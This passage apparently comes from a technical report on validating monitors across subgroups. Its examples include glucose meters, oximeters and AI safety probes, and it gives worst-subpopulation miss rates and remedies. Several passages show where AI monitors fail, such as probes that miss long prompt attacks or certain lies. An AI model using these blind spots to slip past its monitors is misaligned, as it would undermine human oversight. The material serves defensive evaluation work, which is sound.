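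ISO (2026) published the new edition of its standard in April 2026 and withdrew the 2017 edition the same month. The contents list published by the German standards body DIN includes an annex on sample size and "pigmentation differential bias". The FDA's guidance is still a draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, an FDA planning list, described it only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. The final version will replace the 2013 guidance, which contains the 3-point limit on overall error.

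### Glucose monitors and limits for each range

A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar from a sensor under the skin. For monitors that can send their readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps, US regulations set separate accuracy limits for low, middle and high readings (21 CFR 862.1355).

| Monitor's reading | Share that must be close to the blood value | Share that must not be far off |
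|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

More than 87 percent of all readings must also be within 20 percent of the blood value. The manufacturer has to show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor meets each required percentage, so out of 100 independent low readings, at least 92 would have to be within 15 mg/dL. Good accuracy at high glucose can't make up for poor accuracy at low glucose, where a wrong reading could lead a pump to give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

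The regulation groups cases by the monitor's reading, not by the true glucose level. This makes sense for a patient or pump, which can act only on the reading, but it puts missed lows in the middle group, among many normal readings. If a patient's glucose is 60 and the monitor reads 80, the 33 percent error breaks the 15 percent limit but not the 40 percent one. The monitor could still pass easily if 2 percent of middle readings were misses of this kind. To find the miss rate for low glucose, an evaluator has to group cases by the true glucose level as well.

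The regulation also allows no readings below 70 when the true value is above 180, and none above 180 when the true value is below 70. The same monitor is more likely to fail these limits in a larger study. If it makes such an error once in 10,000 readings, it has a 95 percent chance of making none in 500 readings, but only a 61 percent chance in 5,000.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

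All these rules require the evaluator to name the groups. Worst-group error also depends on how finely the evaluator divides them, because a small enough group can have a very high error. Another approach is to fix the minimum size of a group and find the highest average error that any group of that size could have:

W(α) = highest average miss rate over all subpopulations with at least a share α of the events

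In finance, the same calculation is called conditional value at risk. To find W(α), the evaluator ranks the conditions from the highest miss rate to the lowest and takes events from the top until they make up the share α. Monitor A misses 80 percent of events in the rare condition and 2 percent of the rest. Its worst tenth contains all the events from the rare condition, which are 5 percent of the total, and an equal number of ordinary ones, so

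W(0.10) = (0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.10 = 41 percent

| Minimum share of events | Worst average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 5.9% |

The miss rate in the worst tenth is useful when nobody knows the mix in advance. It is an upper limit on the overall miss rate for every mix in which no kind of event becomes more than ten times as common as it was in validation. If the rare condition grows from 5 to 50 percent of events, for example, monitor A misses exactly 41 percent. As with reweighting, the limit holds only if the miss rate within each condition stays the same.

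The evaluator must define subpopulations by circumstances, such as prompt length or temperature, and not by the monitor's results. Otherwise the worst subpopulation would be the missed events, with a miss rate of 100 percent. If many variables are recorded, the evaluator has to estimate how the miss rate depends on them. Ideally, the evaluator should do this on half of the data, then use the other half to measure the miss rate among the tenth of events with the highest estimated miss rate. If the same data were used for both steps, that tenth would tend to include events that the monitor missed by chance.

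A hidden condition can still make the estimated miss rate for the worst tenth much too low. If nobody had recorded the rare condition, that estimate would be 5.9 percent, the same as the average. The only guaranteed upper limit would then be 59 percent, which is the average divided by one tenth.

### Remedies when the operator can read the condition

Prompt length, temperature and engine load are easy to record while a monitor runs, so the operator can treat each case according to its condition.

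A separate threshold works well if the condition has shifted the scores without changing their order. In the earlier example where a condition lowers every score by 2, lowering the threshold by 2 in that condition restores the ordinary miss rate of 16 percent and false alarm rate of 2.3 percent. But the system must identify the condition correctly. If it is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the false alarm rate under ordinary conditions rises to 7 percent and the miss rate in the affected condition rises to 23 percent. A separate threshold doesn't help if the scores in a condition don't distinguish events from harmless cases, because catching 84 percent of events there would mean flagging 84 percent of the harmless cases too.

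For a sensor that reports a measurement, the operator can subtract the bias found in each condition. This requires enough validation data, because the bias estimate also has an error. If the bias is b and the spread of single readings is s, the correction reduces the mean squared error only if the estimate comes from more than (s/b)² independent readings. With a bias of 1 point and a spread of 4, the estimate needs more than 16 readings.

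A second monitor can handle the inputs on which the main one fails. A developer who had only the Gemini attention probe, which missed 88 percent of long attacks, could send long prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 6 percent. The drawback is that a language model would then have to read the longest prompts, which take the most computing.

Running two monitors on every case helps less if both fail in the same condition. Suppose two monitors each have monitor A's miss rates, and an event gets through only if both miss it. Multiplying the pooled miss rates suggests that 0.35 percent of events would get through (5.9 percent of 5.9 percent). If the monitors err independently within each condition, the actual figure is 3.2 percent, because each monitor misses 64 percent of events in the rare condition. The operator should choose the second monitor for its miss rate in that condition rather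 than its average miss rate.

The operator can also turn the monitor off in the bad condition, but then has to decide what happens to those cases. If the operator turns monitor A off in the rare condition and the system lets all of those cases through, the overall miss rate rises from 5.9 to 6.9 percent. If the system instead sends them all to human reviewers who recognise every event, the miss rate falls to 1.9 percent, but the reviewers also have to read every harmless case in that condition. Turning the monitor off is therefore useful only if there is another way to judge those cases.

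### Remedies when the operator cannot read the condition

If the condition is unknown while the monitor is running, people have to improve the monitor's performance in that condition or limit its use. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that the available signals could reveal from failures that require a new kind of measurement. The probes' failure to detect certain kinds of lie is probably of the first kind, since other probes could separate the same lies using the model's activations. A bug in a language-model training program is an example of the second kind. The usual measures of progress looked normal although the calculations were wrong, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the program with a published specification. More training data can help with the first kind of failure but not the second.

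Broader training needs examples of the condition and can take far more resources. Adding long prompts to the training data nearly fixed the Gemini attention probe but took 22 times as many. Broader training may also be less effective than redesigning the monitor. For probes that read only the last token, training on misspelt prompts helped much less with typing errors than reading the activations a few tokens later did.

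Redesigning a physical sensor takes longer, because the manufacturer has to change the hardware and test it again. Philips (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared a new oximeter clip with modified optics. According to the company, the overall RMSE was 1.6 points, and accuracy differed by less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin when the true oxygen level was between 85 and 100 percent. These figures come from laboratory volunteers, and the range excludes the lowest oxygen levels, where skin-tone errors tend to be largest.

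The operator could instead set one threshold low enough for the worst condition. In the example of the shifted scores, this would keep the miss rate at or below 16 percent under every condition, but it would also cause false alarms in half of all harmless cases under ordinary conditions. This is reasonable only where false alarms cause little harm or the worst condition is common.

The easiest remedy is to state a limit of use. In its comments on the FDA draft, the American Medical Association asked for labels that warn of known inaccuracy on some skin tones. As Al-Faruque describes it, the draft asks manufacturers to state whether they tested a device on diverse skin tones, but not on which tones it performed worse. A warning helps only if users can recognise the condition and have an alternative. A driver can tell that a road is unlit and slow down. A nurse who knows that an oximeter reads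 too high on dark skin can order a blood test sooner, but a patient at home can't.

### What a validation report should state

A report should let readers recalculate the verdict for their own mix of cases and their own limits. It should state:

- the decision rule, its limits and any weights, with the date when the evaluator chose them;
- the reference standard, and which cases did not receive it;
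- for each group, the number of true events and harmless cases, and how many separate people, templates or recordings they came from;
- for each group, the misses and false alarms at the threshold the operator will use, as counts with confidence intervals, along with the AUC;
- for a measurement, the bias and spread in each group;
- the mix in the validation data and the mix the operator expects;
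- which groups the evaluator named in advance, which ones came from a search, and how many comparisons the search made;
- conditions that the evaluator did not record, or for which there were too few cases to judge;
- the conditions in which people should not rely on the monitor, and what they should do instead.

Missing results also need to be broken down by group. In its draft, the FDA recommends keeping every enrolled participant in the analysis, explaining any missing readings and listing all pairs of readings by participant. Suppose an oximeter gives no reading in 20 of 100 cases of low oxygen on dark skin and misses 8 of the other 80. The miss rate is 10 percent if the evaluator drops the missing readings and 28 percent if they count as misses. On light skin, where the signal is stronger, the two rates might be nearly the same, so dropping the missing readings would hide part of the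 difference between the groups.
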